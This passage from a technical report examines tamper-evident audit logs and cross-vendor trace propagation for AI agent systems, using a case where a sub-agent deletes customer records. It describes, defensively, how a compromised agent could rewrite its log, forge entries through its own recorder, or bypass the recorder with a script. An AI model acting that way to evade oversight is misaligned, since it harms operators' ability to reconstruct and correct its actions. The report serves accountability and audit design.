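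An audit entry needs little of that text. Mishra and Sharad's events, which include the delegation, averaged 588 bytes. At 40 tool calls per task, 100,000 tasks a day would produce about 2.4 GB of these entries, which is cheap to store.

Privacy is a better reason to collect less, but random sampling is a crude way to protect it. With 1% sampling, customers whose records are kept get no protection, and the investigator loses the other 99% of records. Recording a customer's number instead of the notes, redacting some fields and limiting who can read the log protect every customer. Nian and colleagues suggest similar measures, but their paper doesn't establish which of them leave enough detail for an audit.

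An operator can satisfy engineers and investigators by keeping two separate streams.

| | Telemetry | Audit records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | Spans, timings and perhaps prompts | Every relevant action, with a few fixed fields |
| Sampling | Allowed | None |
| Writing | In batches, in the background | Before the action and again after it |
| If writing fails | The agent continues | The harness pauses the agent or refuses the action |
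| Readers | Engineers | A few authorised people |

Claude Code can support part of this arrangement because it exports traces, metrics and log events separately. An employer can sample the traces, send every event to its security team, and use a hook that runs before each tool call to save the entries it must keep.

Both streams should contain the trace and span identifiers, so that an investigator can move from an audit entry to the detailed trace if it survived. The audit entry also needs the instance identifier. If it had only `c47d…` and the sampler had dropped the trace, the matching span would be gone, and the investigator would again be unable to tell which of A, B and C acted. The audit stream also needs protection against later changes and its own retention period, because an entry is of little use on day 40 if someone could have edited it unnoticed or if it expired on day 30.

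## Tamper evidence: showing that a log has not been changed

Restricting who can edit an audit log doesn't prove that nobody changed agent B's name to agent C's, because the person with the most reason to change it may be the one who keeps the log.

A tamper-proof log cannot be altered after it is written, while a tamper-evident log can be, but a later check will expose the change. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that tamper-proof systems need special hardware, such as a storage device that never overwrites an entry, and slow busy machines down. Tamper evidence needs only software, yet few agent systems have it. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or otherwise cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

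Both kinds of log make it possible to detect changes to a record, but not errors in what was originally recorded. If a faulty harness recorded B's deletion as A's, a successful check on day 40 would confirm only that the record had not been changed since.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. With SHA-256, the usual choice, the hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A hash chain computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

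```
h(0) = a fixed starting value
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || r(i) )
```

Here `H` is the hash function, `r(i)` is the i-th record and `||` means joining two pieces of data end to end. Part of the employer's log might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 210 | B reads a customer's notes | `5b0e` | `91c4` |
| 211 | B calls `customers.delete` | `91c4` | `e27a` |
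| 212 | The call succeeds, count 4,112 | `e27a` | `06df` |
| 213 | C reads a customer record | `06df` | `b83c` |

If somebody changes B to C in entry 211, the entry's hash changes to, say, `4fd1`, but entry 212 still contains the old hash, `e27a`. A program that recomputes the chain stops at this mismatch.

However, computing the hashes requires no secret, so the same person could recompute every hash from 211 onwards in a fraction of a second, and the altered chain would pass the check. The chain reveals the change only if someone that person can't influence has kept a later hash, such as `b83c`.

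Cutting off the end of a log takes even less work. If an intruder deletes everything after entry 210, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, so replaying it does not reveal the deletion. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) states that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but replay detects a gap in the middle, not a missing end.

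A closing record can help reveal that someone has deleted records from the end of a log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, recommends ending each session with a record that contains a hash of all the session's record hashes. But the format doesn't require this record, so a chain without one may come from an agent that crashed. An intruder who controls the file can also write a new closing record for the shortened chain.

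### Keys that protect the past

A secret key makes the chain harder to rebuild. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only somebody with the key can compute or check. If the key stays on the machine, an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too, so forward-secure logging replaces it after every entry:

```
tag(i) = MAC( k(i), r(i) )
k(i+1) = H( k(i) )        and then erase k(i)
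```

An auditor keeps the first key elsewhere and can derive all the others from it. Suppose planted text leads B to take over the employer's machine at 14:03:20, when the log has reached entry 213. The machine then holds only `k(214)`. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, B can't work out `k(211)` or produce a valid tag for an altered entry 211. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this protection in 1997 as forward integrity, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a logging scheme around the same idea. It protects only entries written before the takeover, because B can write anything from entry 214 onwards and tag it correctly.

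The entry must also be tagged before the intruder gains control. Many logging programs queue events and process them moments later, so an intruder who gains control quickly enough can edit the queue. Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, avoids this delay by tagging each event inside the Linux kernel as it occurs and immediately replacing the key.

Forward-secure keys don't automatically stop truncation. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored every tag in readable form beside its entry, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and present an older tag as the current one. Nitro instead combines all entries into one running tag, overwrites the old value each time, and encrypts the copies it occasionally saves. An intruder who cut the log back to entry 210 would need the running tag from that point, which no longer exists in readable form.

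Speed matters because an overloaded logger loses entries. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2% of its log data, while QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98%. Losses can also cause false alarms, because an auditor can't distinguish an entry lost after the logger tagged it from one that somebody deleted. Nitro records kernel events, so it could protect the process records from Dana's case but not the contents of B's encrypted call to the tool server.

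Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also forge one, so the employer's auditor could not use these tags to convince the tool company in a dispute. That would require a digital signature, which outsiders can check but not forge.

### Merkle-tree logs

A hash chain is also awkward to show to outsiders. To prove that entry 211 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the employer would have to hand over every later entry, or at least a fingerprint of each. A Merkle tree, a structure that Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted for logs in 2009, makes the proof much shorter. It hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, until one hash remains, called the root. For eight entries, with B's deletion as entry 2, the tree looks like this:

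```
root
├── N(0-3)
│   ├── N(0-1)
│   │   ├── L0
│   │   └── L1
│   └── N(2-3)
│       ├── L2   B's deletion
│       └── L3
└── N(4-7)   hash of entries 4 to 7, built the same way

L(i) = H( 0 || r(i) )
N    = H( 1 || left || right )
```

The leading 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off an internal hash as an entry. An inclusion proof for the deletion consists of the three hashes that a verifier can't compute from the entry alone, which are `L3`, `N(0-1)` and `N(4-7)`:

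```
N(2-3) = H( 1 || L2     || L3 )
N(0-3) = H( 1 || N(0-1) || N(2-3) )
root   = H( 1 || N(0-3) || N(4-7) )
```

A Merkle inclusion proof lets an auditor recompute the log's root hash from one entry, such as the record of a deletion, and a short list of other hashes. If the result matches the root that the log's operator has signed, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof reveals nothing readable about the other entries.

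A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an investigator kept `N(0-3)`, the root from when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies `N(4-7)`. The investigator hashes the two together and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, the check would fail. Most log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

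An outside party that has kept a recent signed root and the number of entries it covered can also detect truncation. Certificate Transparency, the best-known use of logs with signed roots, publishes the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that a site's owner can notice one issued to an impostor.

### Two versions of one log

An operator can still keep two trees. Suppose the tool company shows the employer a log in which B made the deletion, and shows its insurer one in which a maintenance job made it. Each log has a signed root, valid inclusion proofs and a consistent history. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Neither the employer nor the insurer can detect it alone, but if they compare the two signed roots for the same number of entries, the mismatch proves that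 the operator cheated.

Outside parties called witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness remembers the last root it saw. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Witnesses don't need to see the log entries. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. If readers require signatures from *k* out of *n* witnesses, any two groups of *k* share at least 2*k* − *n* members, and all of the shared members would have to cheat for the operator to get conflicting histories accepted. If readers require three signatures out of five, a single corrupt witness could be enough. Requiring four raises that number to three, but the log would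 stall whenever two witnesses were offline.

### SCITT, the IETF's general design

Certificate Transparency handles only certificates. The IETF's SCITT architecture (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) generalises it to any signed statement. Birkholz and colleagues wrote it mainly for software supply chains, where a statement might be a list of a program's components, but the design doesn't depend on the content. If the employer's recorder used it for B's deletion, the steps would be:

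1. The recorder signs a statement about the deletion, or about a hash of the entry if the contents are sensitive.
2. The transparency service, which runs the log, checks the signature and applies its registration policy. The policy is itself an entry in the log, so auditors can repeat the check.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof of inclusion.

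The recorder stores the receipt with the entry. On day 40 an investigator can check the receipt with only the service's public key, even if the service is offline. Microsoft, which runs a signing transparency service, describes the check as hashing the entry, following the proof up to the root and verifying the signature on the root.

The architecture requires that a service never equivocate, but how the service meets this requirement depends on the chosen data structure. An issuer can register one statement with several services so that no single operator can hide it. A dishonest issuer can still register a false statement, but Birkholz and colleagues respond that the issuer remains accountable for it because the log preserves the signed statement.

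The architecture became a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's document list, the companion specification for the service's programming interface is with the RFC editors, and the IETF's steering group will consider one receipt format on 17 December. The list also has 39 related drafts, 15 of them with agents in the title, including one that would connect records of agent actions to OpenTelemetry. None of the 39 is a working-group document, so an employer that wants to register agent actions has a standard for the envelope that holds a record but not for the record's contents.

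### Logs built for agents

Ojewale and colleagues published a small Python library that writes hash-chained log entries, and a verifier that reports where a chain first breaks. The entries cover training runs, evaluations, deployments and human approvals. For requests to a running model, they contain mostly hashes and timings. Nian and colleagues point out that the log covers a model's lifecycle but not an agent's tool calls or sub-agents. In Dana's case, it could help show who approved version 12 of `record-cleaner`, but not which copy deleted the records. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements.

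Sharif's format does cover tool calls and delegation. It forbids branching within a session, so A, B and C would each have their own chain, and the orchestrator's entry for starting B would contain B's session identifier. This distinguishes the three even if their `agent_id` values match. They might match because the format describes `agent_id` as identifying an instance but recommends a value that survives restarts. If somebody deleted B's entire chain, the chains of A and C would still verify, and only the orchestrator's entry would show that B's session had existed.

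For privacy, the format stores a hash of a tool call's parameters instead of the parameters. An investigator who suspects that B used the filter `duplicate = true` can't read the filter from the log, but can hash the suspected parameters and compare the result with the stored hash. Anyone else with the log can test guesses the same way. Sharif's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing, and the current version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027.

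*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports the fullest measurements. Its recorder writes an eight-part entry for each action: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had read, the code versions, and who delegated the work. It chains the entries, then groups every 100 into an "epoch" with its own Merkle root, `M(t)`. The epochs form a second chain, `R(t) = H( M(t) || R(t-1) )`, and the recorder publishes each `R(t)` on a public blockchain.

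To test it, they tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle epochs | With published roots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figures reflect one missed change in ten, at the final entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. The Merkle layer catches that change because the verifier compares the entry with a hash that the recorder saved when it closed the epoch. An intruder who could also rewrite the saved hashes would escape detection, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether the end of a log has been cut off after a break-in requires copies on another machine. The results confirm that each layer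 works as its mathematics predicts when the saved hashes are intact.

The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds to log each event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON logging. Closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the blockchain transaction. At 40 tool calls per task and the median time per event, logging takes about 2 milliseconds per task. A replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed the same pattern with smaller numbers.

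Much of the practical benefit in the tests came from the structured fields, not the cryptography. A search of the plain log for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only that one.

Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. The top level doesn't specify who holds the signing key. If the tool company holds it, the company can rewrite a month of entries, sign them again and still get the top grade. Only a root or receipt held by someone else would expose the change.

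### Public blockchain or transparency log?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain suits disputes between organisations because the parties don't need to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Both sides must accept the operator of a transparency log, whereas a public blockchain has no single operator. Its record also survives even if the company that wrote the log goes out of business.

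Cost is no longer a serious objection, at least on the cheaper networks that settle their transactions on Ethereum. At assumed prices, the paper estimates a cost of $2.30 on such a network for 100,000 events in epochs of 100, against $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The cost depends on the number of roots, not events, so at the same rates a company that published one root a minute would pay about $3.30 a day however many agents it ran, or about $9,900 on Ethereum.

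Publishing a log's roots on a blockchain still requires some arrangement in advance, despite the claim that no prior agreement is necessary. A verifier must know which blockchain address belongs to the tool company, so the company has to publish the address somewhere else. Otherwise, it could keep two versions of its log under two addresses and reveal whichever suited it. The blockchain also stores only the roots, so the parties still need an arrangement for keeping and disclosing the entries. Companies whose agents use each other's tools usually have a contract already, in which they could name a log and its witnesses.

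Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test a transparency log or any other alternative to a blockchain. They accept that ordinary hash chains with write-once storage are enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two companies with an agreed auditor. Dana's employer and the tool company fit the second case. The case for a blockchain is stronger where agents deal with strangers, or where neither side would accept any log operator the other proposed.

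Either way, entries can be rewritten until the next root is published. At one event a second and 100 events per epoch, that leaves a window of up to 100 seconds, and B existed for only 116. An employer with short-lived agents should therefore also publish a root whenever an instance exits.

### What an intact log can still get wrong

If B deleted the records through a script that bypassed the recorder, every hash, signature and receipt would still be valid on day 40, and the log would have no record of the deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that all events do. A missing epoch breaks the second chain, but an event that the recorder never received does not.

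Sequence numbers help detect missing entries if they are assigned before an entry can be lost. If the recorder assigns them, they reveal entries lost afterward but not events that never reached the recorder. If B's harness numbered each call and the tool server stored the number, a call 17 at the tool server with no call 17 in the employer's log would reveal the gap. A call that a script made directly to the server would have no number, which would suggest that it bypassed the harness.

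A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder writes at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, so a missing one means something has failed. If the recorder wrote one every ten seconds and somebody switched it off for a minute around 14:03, several would be missing. Heartbeats don't reveal when a running recorder leaves out a single event. Somebody also has to check that roots are published on time, because an operator could delay one to gain time for editing.

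False entries are harder to catch, because the log preserves them just as it preserves true ones. But tamper evidence makes lying more difficult, because the liar must choose the false version when writing the entry, before knowing what an investigator will ask or what other records will turn up.

An agent that controls its own recorder can write false entries with valid hashes. This could happen in Dana's case if the log file or its signing key were in the sandbox where A, B and C run shell commands. Signing each record with the agent's own key, as Sharif's format allows, wouldn't help, because the agent could sign the false entries too. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent which records itself can produce useful telemetry but can't give a third party evidence that nobody can later deny. They want the audit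 store to be separate from the agent. In AGTP-LOG, a draft on the IETF website (2026) that expired in November, the platform that runs the log signs each entry, so an agent can't forge its own history.

The recorder should at least run under a different user account from the sub-agents, and preferably on a different machine. That keeps B away from the log but not the employer's administrators, who may also have a reason to alter it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway in protected hardware that produces signed evidence of which program is running. An outsider could then check that the employer hadn't replaced the recorder with one that skips certain events, though a stolen hardware key would defeat the check.

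The best independent check is often the log of whoever received the call. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each service record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. If the employer's entry 211 and the tool server's entry agree on the time, the filter and the count, one company could have falsified both only by deceiving the other or conspiring with it. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the investigator may need the database's own log to tell which. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't help when a service refuses to record what happened or when all the parties collude.

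## Where traces break between vendors and tool servers

An investigator can compare the employer's log with the tool company's only if some value appears in both. The trace identifier should be that value, but B's call could lose it between the two companies or reach a server that doesn't use it. The gap on day 40 depends on where the trace broke.

| Cause of the break | What the investigator finds |
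| --- | --- |
| The client sends no context | A trace that begins at the tool server, with no sign of a caller |
| A proxy removes or changes the header | The same, or a parent identifier that matches nothing the employer recorded |
| The server ignores the context | Two unconnected traces, although B's call carried the right values |
| The receiver starts a new trace on purpose | A new trace, sometimes with a link back to B's call |
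| A queue or timer separates the request from the work | The request in one trace and the deletion in another |
| The model provider runs the tool or the agent | A tool call in the transcript with no span for it, or no telemetry at all |
| The agent works through a browser | A deletion by Dana |

### Context that never arrives

According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends `traceparent` to Anthropic's API but not to third-party model providers. By default it also omits the header when a developer points it at a custom proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. The same setting controls the header on HTTP calls to tool servers and the `TRACEPARENT` variable for shell commands. An employer that sends model requests through its own proxy, perhaps to keep a record of them, could therefore break the trace between B and the tool server, even if B's delete call doesn't go through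 the proxy. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT` to 1 restores the trace.

Claude Code gives scripts the trace context but does not pass on its own telemetry settings, including the address that receives the spans. A script that B ran could therefore create a span with the right parent but fail to deliver it, unless someone had separately given the script an address.

OpenClaw removes or replaces any `traceparent` a plugin supplies, so plugins can't falsify where their calls came from. If OpenClaw has no real span to refer to, it sends no header. This leaves a gap in the trace, but investigators don't have to search for a parent span that was never recorded.

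Traces can also break at the machines between vendors and tool servers. W3C requires tracing vendors to pass on the `traceparent` header, but plenty of middleware predates the standard. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, names routers, service meshes (software that manages traffic among a company's own services) and messaging systems as places where older tracing headers disappeared. A platform can also interfere with the standard header. Last9's *Fixing Broken Traces in GCP Cloud Run* describes a workaround for Google's hosting service: the sender puts a second copy of the trace context in a backup header, and the receiver reads that copy first.

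Some gateways drop only part of the context. An MCP gateway from IBM continues the caller's trace, but its sample configuration doesn't pass baggage to external services. Those services would receive B's trace identifier but not a readable label such as `subagent=B`.

### Servers that ignore or refuse the context

MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, as Langfuse's *MCP Tracing* explains. The traces join only if the client sends its trace context in `_meta` and the server restores it. If the tool company's developers didn't write the code to restore it, the server would record the deletion in a separate trace. Langfuse describes separate traces as useful when different teams manage the client and the server, as Dana's employer and the tool company do.

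A server can also join the trace but record some of its own work in a separate one. JetBrains' *Limitations*, for a tracing library used with Kotlin, warns that a common way of waiting for background work detaches the spans inside it, so they appear as separate traces. In Dana's case, the tool server's first span `58b3…` could have the right parent while the delete command `9e62…` sat in another trace.

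Other servers refuse the context deliberately. Thwaites (2023), in *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET*, notes that the W3C standard doesn't define how far a trace should travel. A public service that accepts every caller's identifiers may end up with traces with no root span, or with several unrelated calls in one trace. W3C adds that a malicious caller could set the sampled flag on every request, which would overload the service or run up its tracing bill. For these reasons, OpenTelemetry suggests ignoring or sanitising context from untrusted sources.

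Tracing products make this a setting. Datadog offers three:

- `continue` joins the caller's trace.
- `restart` begins a new trace and keeps the caller's context as a link.
- `ignore` begins a new trace and discards the caller's context.

Elastic continues traces by default and can restart all of them or only some.

`restart` is a reasonable compromise for a tool company. It protects the company's data from strangers, and on day 40 the link still leads from the deletion to `c47d…`. But the link is in the tool company's store, so the employer can't find it by searching its own store and would have to ask the tool company to search for links that contain `7c1e…`. W3C wants vendors to keep restarts rare and suggests, for example, restarting only on authentication requests to or from outside services.

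### Queues and scheduled jobs

Suppose the tool server had accepted B's request, put it in a queue and let another program carry it out overnight. The HTTP request that carried `traceparent` would have ended hours before the deletion. The trace context reaches the second program only if the server saves it with the queued message and that program reads it back. If a message format has no field for the context, OpenTelemetry tells developers to find a place for it and remove it before the receiver processes the message. Claude Code similarly saves the context when a hook postpones a tool call.

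Actions triggered by a timer are harder to trace. For example, the delete tool may only mark records as duplicates, leaving a nightly job at the tool company to remove them. The job has no caller, so it correctly starts its own trace, and an investigator who follows the deletion back finds only the job's schedule. B's call, which marked the records, is in a different trace and looks harmless. The job could store the identifier of the call that marked each record, but if it doesn't, the two traces share only the record numbers.

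### Tools and agents on the model provider's side

Some tools never run on the customer's machines. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) distinguishes client tools, which the customer's application runs, from Anthropic's server tools, which Anthropic runs. Calls to both appear as blocks in the conversation with the model, not as trace objects, so an investigator has to reconstruct them from the message history. By contrast, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records model replies, tool calls and handovers in a built-in trace. If B had picked up planted text through a search that Anthropic ran, the employer's spans might show nothing unusual, and the evidence would be in B's transcript.

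The whole agent can also run on the provider's side. Telemetry settings on employees' computers don't apply to Claude Code's cloud sessions, so the employer has to configure telemetry again, either in the settings that Anthropic's servers distribute or in the cloud environment's variables. The employer must also allow the sessions to reach the service that collects the data. Sessions started by tagging Claude in a Slack channel don't receive the distributed settings, so only the environment's variables work for them. An employer that collects traces from every laptop could therefore have none from a job that Dana started in Slack.

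### Agents that act through a browser

If the customer database had only a website, B might have used it in a browser where Dana was already logged in. The browser would send Dana's cookie, which tells the site who is logged in, and the site would log the deletion as Dana's. Neither the cookie nor the log entry would show that an agent was involved, let alone which one.

Adding trace headers to the browser's traffic is not a simple fix. W3C warns that a request from one site's page to another site may fail if the receiving site doesn't allow the headers. A site that accepted them would still have to store them.

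Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest labeling an agent's credential to distinguish AI-driven software from a client that a person operates. This helps only if the agent has its own credential, and an agent in Dana's browser uses hers. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to them on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. Kühlewind and Birkholz's September version still bases delegation on OAuth. For now, the site's log has to be read alongside the employer's transcripts, and without them Dana may find it hard to show that she didn't delete the records herself.

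### How common the breaks are

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many MCP servers store or forward trace context. Counting them from outside wouldn't be easy, because a server that stores `traceparent` can send the same reply as one that discards it. *Ads for Agents* (2026) contacted 332,130 remote endpoints on 12 November 2026, found 98,542 servers with at least one tool and called 355,460 tools to look for advertisements. It could check for advertisements this way because they are visible in tool results, whereas log entries aren't.

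Login requirements are a further obstacle. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to reach 179 listed servers in June 2025 and succeeded with 76, of which 63 required credentials to view their tools.

Better numbers exist for the client side. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found logging in 90.8% of 1,723 applications on GitHub. A log entry doesn't have to contain a trace identifier, though, so this figure doesn't give a useful minimum for how many calls an investigator could match.

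Sohail found 65 of the 76 reachable servers on Cloudflare's network. According to Cloudflare's *Known limitations*, the automatic tracing in Workers, its service for running small programs, doesn't pass trace identifiers to services outside Cloudflare. In May, Cloudflare (2026) fixed a related fault, so that calls between one customer's own Workers no longer produce separate traces, and named outside services as the next step. The limitation affects at most 65 of the reachable servers in Sohail's sample, and probably fewer, because a server can sit behind Cloudflare's network without running on Workers and developers can copy the identifier by hand. The sample also draws heavily on one commercial registry, which supplied 150 of the 179 servers.

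A researcher could at least measure forwarding by having tools fetch a web page the researcher controls, giving each call a known trace identifier, and checking which identifiers arrive.

### Why companies keep traces to themselves

Traces would break less often if companies shared them, but a trace reveals a lot about the company that shares it. Kühlewind and Birkholz list what an outsider can learn from the context that accompanies a call. A constant trace identifier reveals that a workflow exists and roughly how big it is, a delegation chain reveals who took part earlier, and parent identifiers reveal how the workflow is organised. If the orchestrator's sub-agents made 240 calls under `7c1e…`, the tool company would know they belonged to one job. After a month of nightly runs, it could estimate how fast the employer's customer list was growing.

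The tool company also has information to protect. Its spans would show which databases and suppliers it uses and where its service is slow, and a span for a batch job might link to other customers' requests. Tracing carries similar risks outside agent systems. IETF's *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft about managing network equipment, warns that unauthorised parties could use the headers to infer a map of the network.

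W3C calls the privacy concerns about `traceparent` "theoretical rather than practical". Kühlewind and Birkholz write of their own, richer context that the concerns "are not theoretical", because people already use trace data to profile accounts and to do reconnaissance before an attack. The two statements are partly about different data, since `traceparent` contains only two random numbers and no names. But those numbers are enough to count calls and group them by job, so W3C's phrase seems to understate the risk. Doty, who reviewed the specification's privacy in 2020, complained that it minimised some risks and left remedies unspecified or even discouraged them. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) now requires the next revision to include defences against fingerprinting (recognising the same party again from technical details) and other privacy risks.

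### Opaque and pairwise identifiers

Companies can keep their traces private and still leave an investigator something to match. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of delegation, at the company's boundary, with an opaque identifier, a value that means nothing to the receiver. The employer's gateway might send `q-5f20` with B's call and save one row:

`q-5f20 → trace 7c1e…, span c47d…, instance inst-b`

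On day 40, the tool company gives the employer the identifier stored with the deletion, `q-5f20`, and the employer looks it up. Neither company has to give the other access to its traces. The row the employer looks up has to be kept as long as the audit records, because without it the identifier can't be matched to an agent instance.

A pairwise identifier is one that the employer uses with a single service. If the tool company and an email provider each receive a different identifier for Dana's request, they can't discover by comparing logs that they worked on the same job. The employer could save the table above for each service, or compute the identifiers from the trace identifier with a secret key:

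`id(tool company) = MAC( key(tool company), 7c1e… )`

To work backwards, it would compute the identifier of every trace from that day and look for a match. This takes well under a second for 100,000 traces but requires the old key and a list of the day's trace identifiers.

If the new value from either method replaces the trace identifier itself, the two companies may go back to keeping different traces, because consistent sampling relies on the identifier's last digits. If the service doesn't need to group calls at all, Kühlewind and Birkholz would let the sender encrypt the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it.

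### Joining records without a trace

When no shared identifier survives, an investigator has to match the two companies' records on whatever else they have in common.

| Value | What it can match | The error it invites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request identifier | One request in two logs | Missing the attempt that did the damage, because a retry usually has a new identifier |
| Token identifier | Everything done with one credential | Treating A, B and C as one caller |
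| Resource name | Every action on one customer record | Blaming whoever touched the record last, or confusing two records that had the same number at different times |
| Time | Events at about the same moment | Picking the wrong one of several parallel calls |

Request identifiers are the most precise way to match records, and they are sometimes kept longer than traces. Cloudflare keeps its account audit log for 18 months, and each entry includes the web request's identifier and details of the token used. Retries make matching harder. Claude Code records a separate client request identifier for each attempt at a model request, so one reply in B's transcript can correspond to several entries in the provider's records.

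Even if a trace identifier survives, it can fail to match because one system has shortened it. Some older tracing systems store only eight bytes, and W3C tells them to keep the right-hand half. The tool company might have stored Dana's trace under `8e3307ab51f0c9d2`, or under the same digits with sixteen zeros in front, and a search for the full identifier, `7c1e…`, would find neither.

Timestamps are the least reliable way to match the two companies' records. If the three sub-agents together made six calls a second, and the companies' clocks might differ by half a second in either direction, about six calls would fit any one entry. Cloudflare Workers add another error. To defend against attacks that rely on precise timing, their clock advances only when the program reads or sends data, so an entry's timestamp can be earlier than the event it records.

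Combining two weak joins can produce a good one, because few calls would match the deletion on all three of account, filter and second. The combination fails when two instances did the same thing, such as when the orchestrator had replaced a failed sub-agent with another on the same task.

The employer can also match its logs to the tool company's more reliably without needing the tool company to trust it. If the tool server returns its own request identifier with each result and the harness stores it, the employer can identify the deletion request in the tool company's logs, even though the tool company ignored `traceparent`. Claude Code already does this with Anthropic's API by saving the API's trace reference as a link. W3C's charter includes plans for a standard way to carry such context in responses.

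### The Kühlewind and Birkholz architecture

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a fuller answer, in which every party records its own behaviour and a shared "audit context" links the records. Their example is a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records from all three companies, the traveller can't tell whose agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

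The proposal is an individual draft. Version 01 dates from 7 September 2026 and expires in March 2027. It has four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | An example from Dana's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and conversations between agents | Dana's request to tidy the database |
| Action | An effect, at the point where it happened | The deletion of 4,112 records |
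| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The orchestrator letting B merge records until 14:30 |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as an approval or a revocation | Someone extending B's permission from merging to deleting |

Reading the last type in order shows what B was allowed to do at 14:03:07, even if its permissions changed a minute later.

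The audit context contains a trace identifier, a reference to the previous event, the acting party and the party it acts for. Kühlewind and Birkholz regard W3C's trace context as a possible basis, though it would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions. They leave open whether the context should travel in new HTTP headers or inside the access token. A proxy that discards unfamiliar headers would discard the new ones too, whereas removing the token would make the call fail, so somebody would notice. But a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it. If B used one token for forty calls, the token could identify B but not the individual call, so the best design may need both the headers and the token.

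No central service matches the records, so the scheme works only if every party keeps the shared identifiers. A tool company that now discards incoming trace context would have to start storing it.

Some of the draft is unfinished. In its overview, services write "service records", which are not one of the four record types, and its definition of an action record also seems to cover what a service would write. The actor in its examples is `agent-42`, but it is unclear whether that is an agent definition or an agent instance. The field names are placeholders.

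Kühlewind and Birkholz leave three problems unsolved: services that refuse to record, collusion among all the parties, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. A tool company's refusal to record would hurt Dana's employer most, because the deletion happened on that company's side.

Progress towards a standard has stalled. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, arguing that logs, traces and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened but offer no common way to connect the parts across organisations. The IETF declined on 6 July 2026, two months before version 01 appeared. Until a group takes up the work, Dana's employer and the tool company would have to agree, most likely in their contract, which identifiers each will store and return.

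## How long the law requires logs to be kept

An identifier that both companies agree to store is useful on day 40 only if both still have it. Some laws require companies to keep logs for a minimum period, while data protection law pushes them to delete logs sooner. Where no law applies, the product's default setting usually determines how long logs are kept.

### The EU AI Act's six months

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it (Articles 19 and 26(6), as amended, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI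 Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

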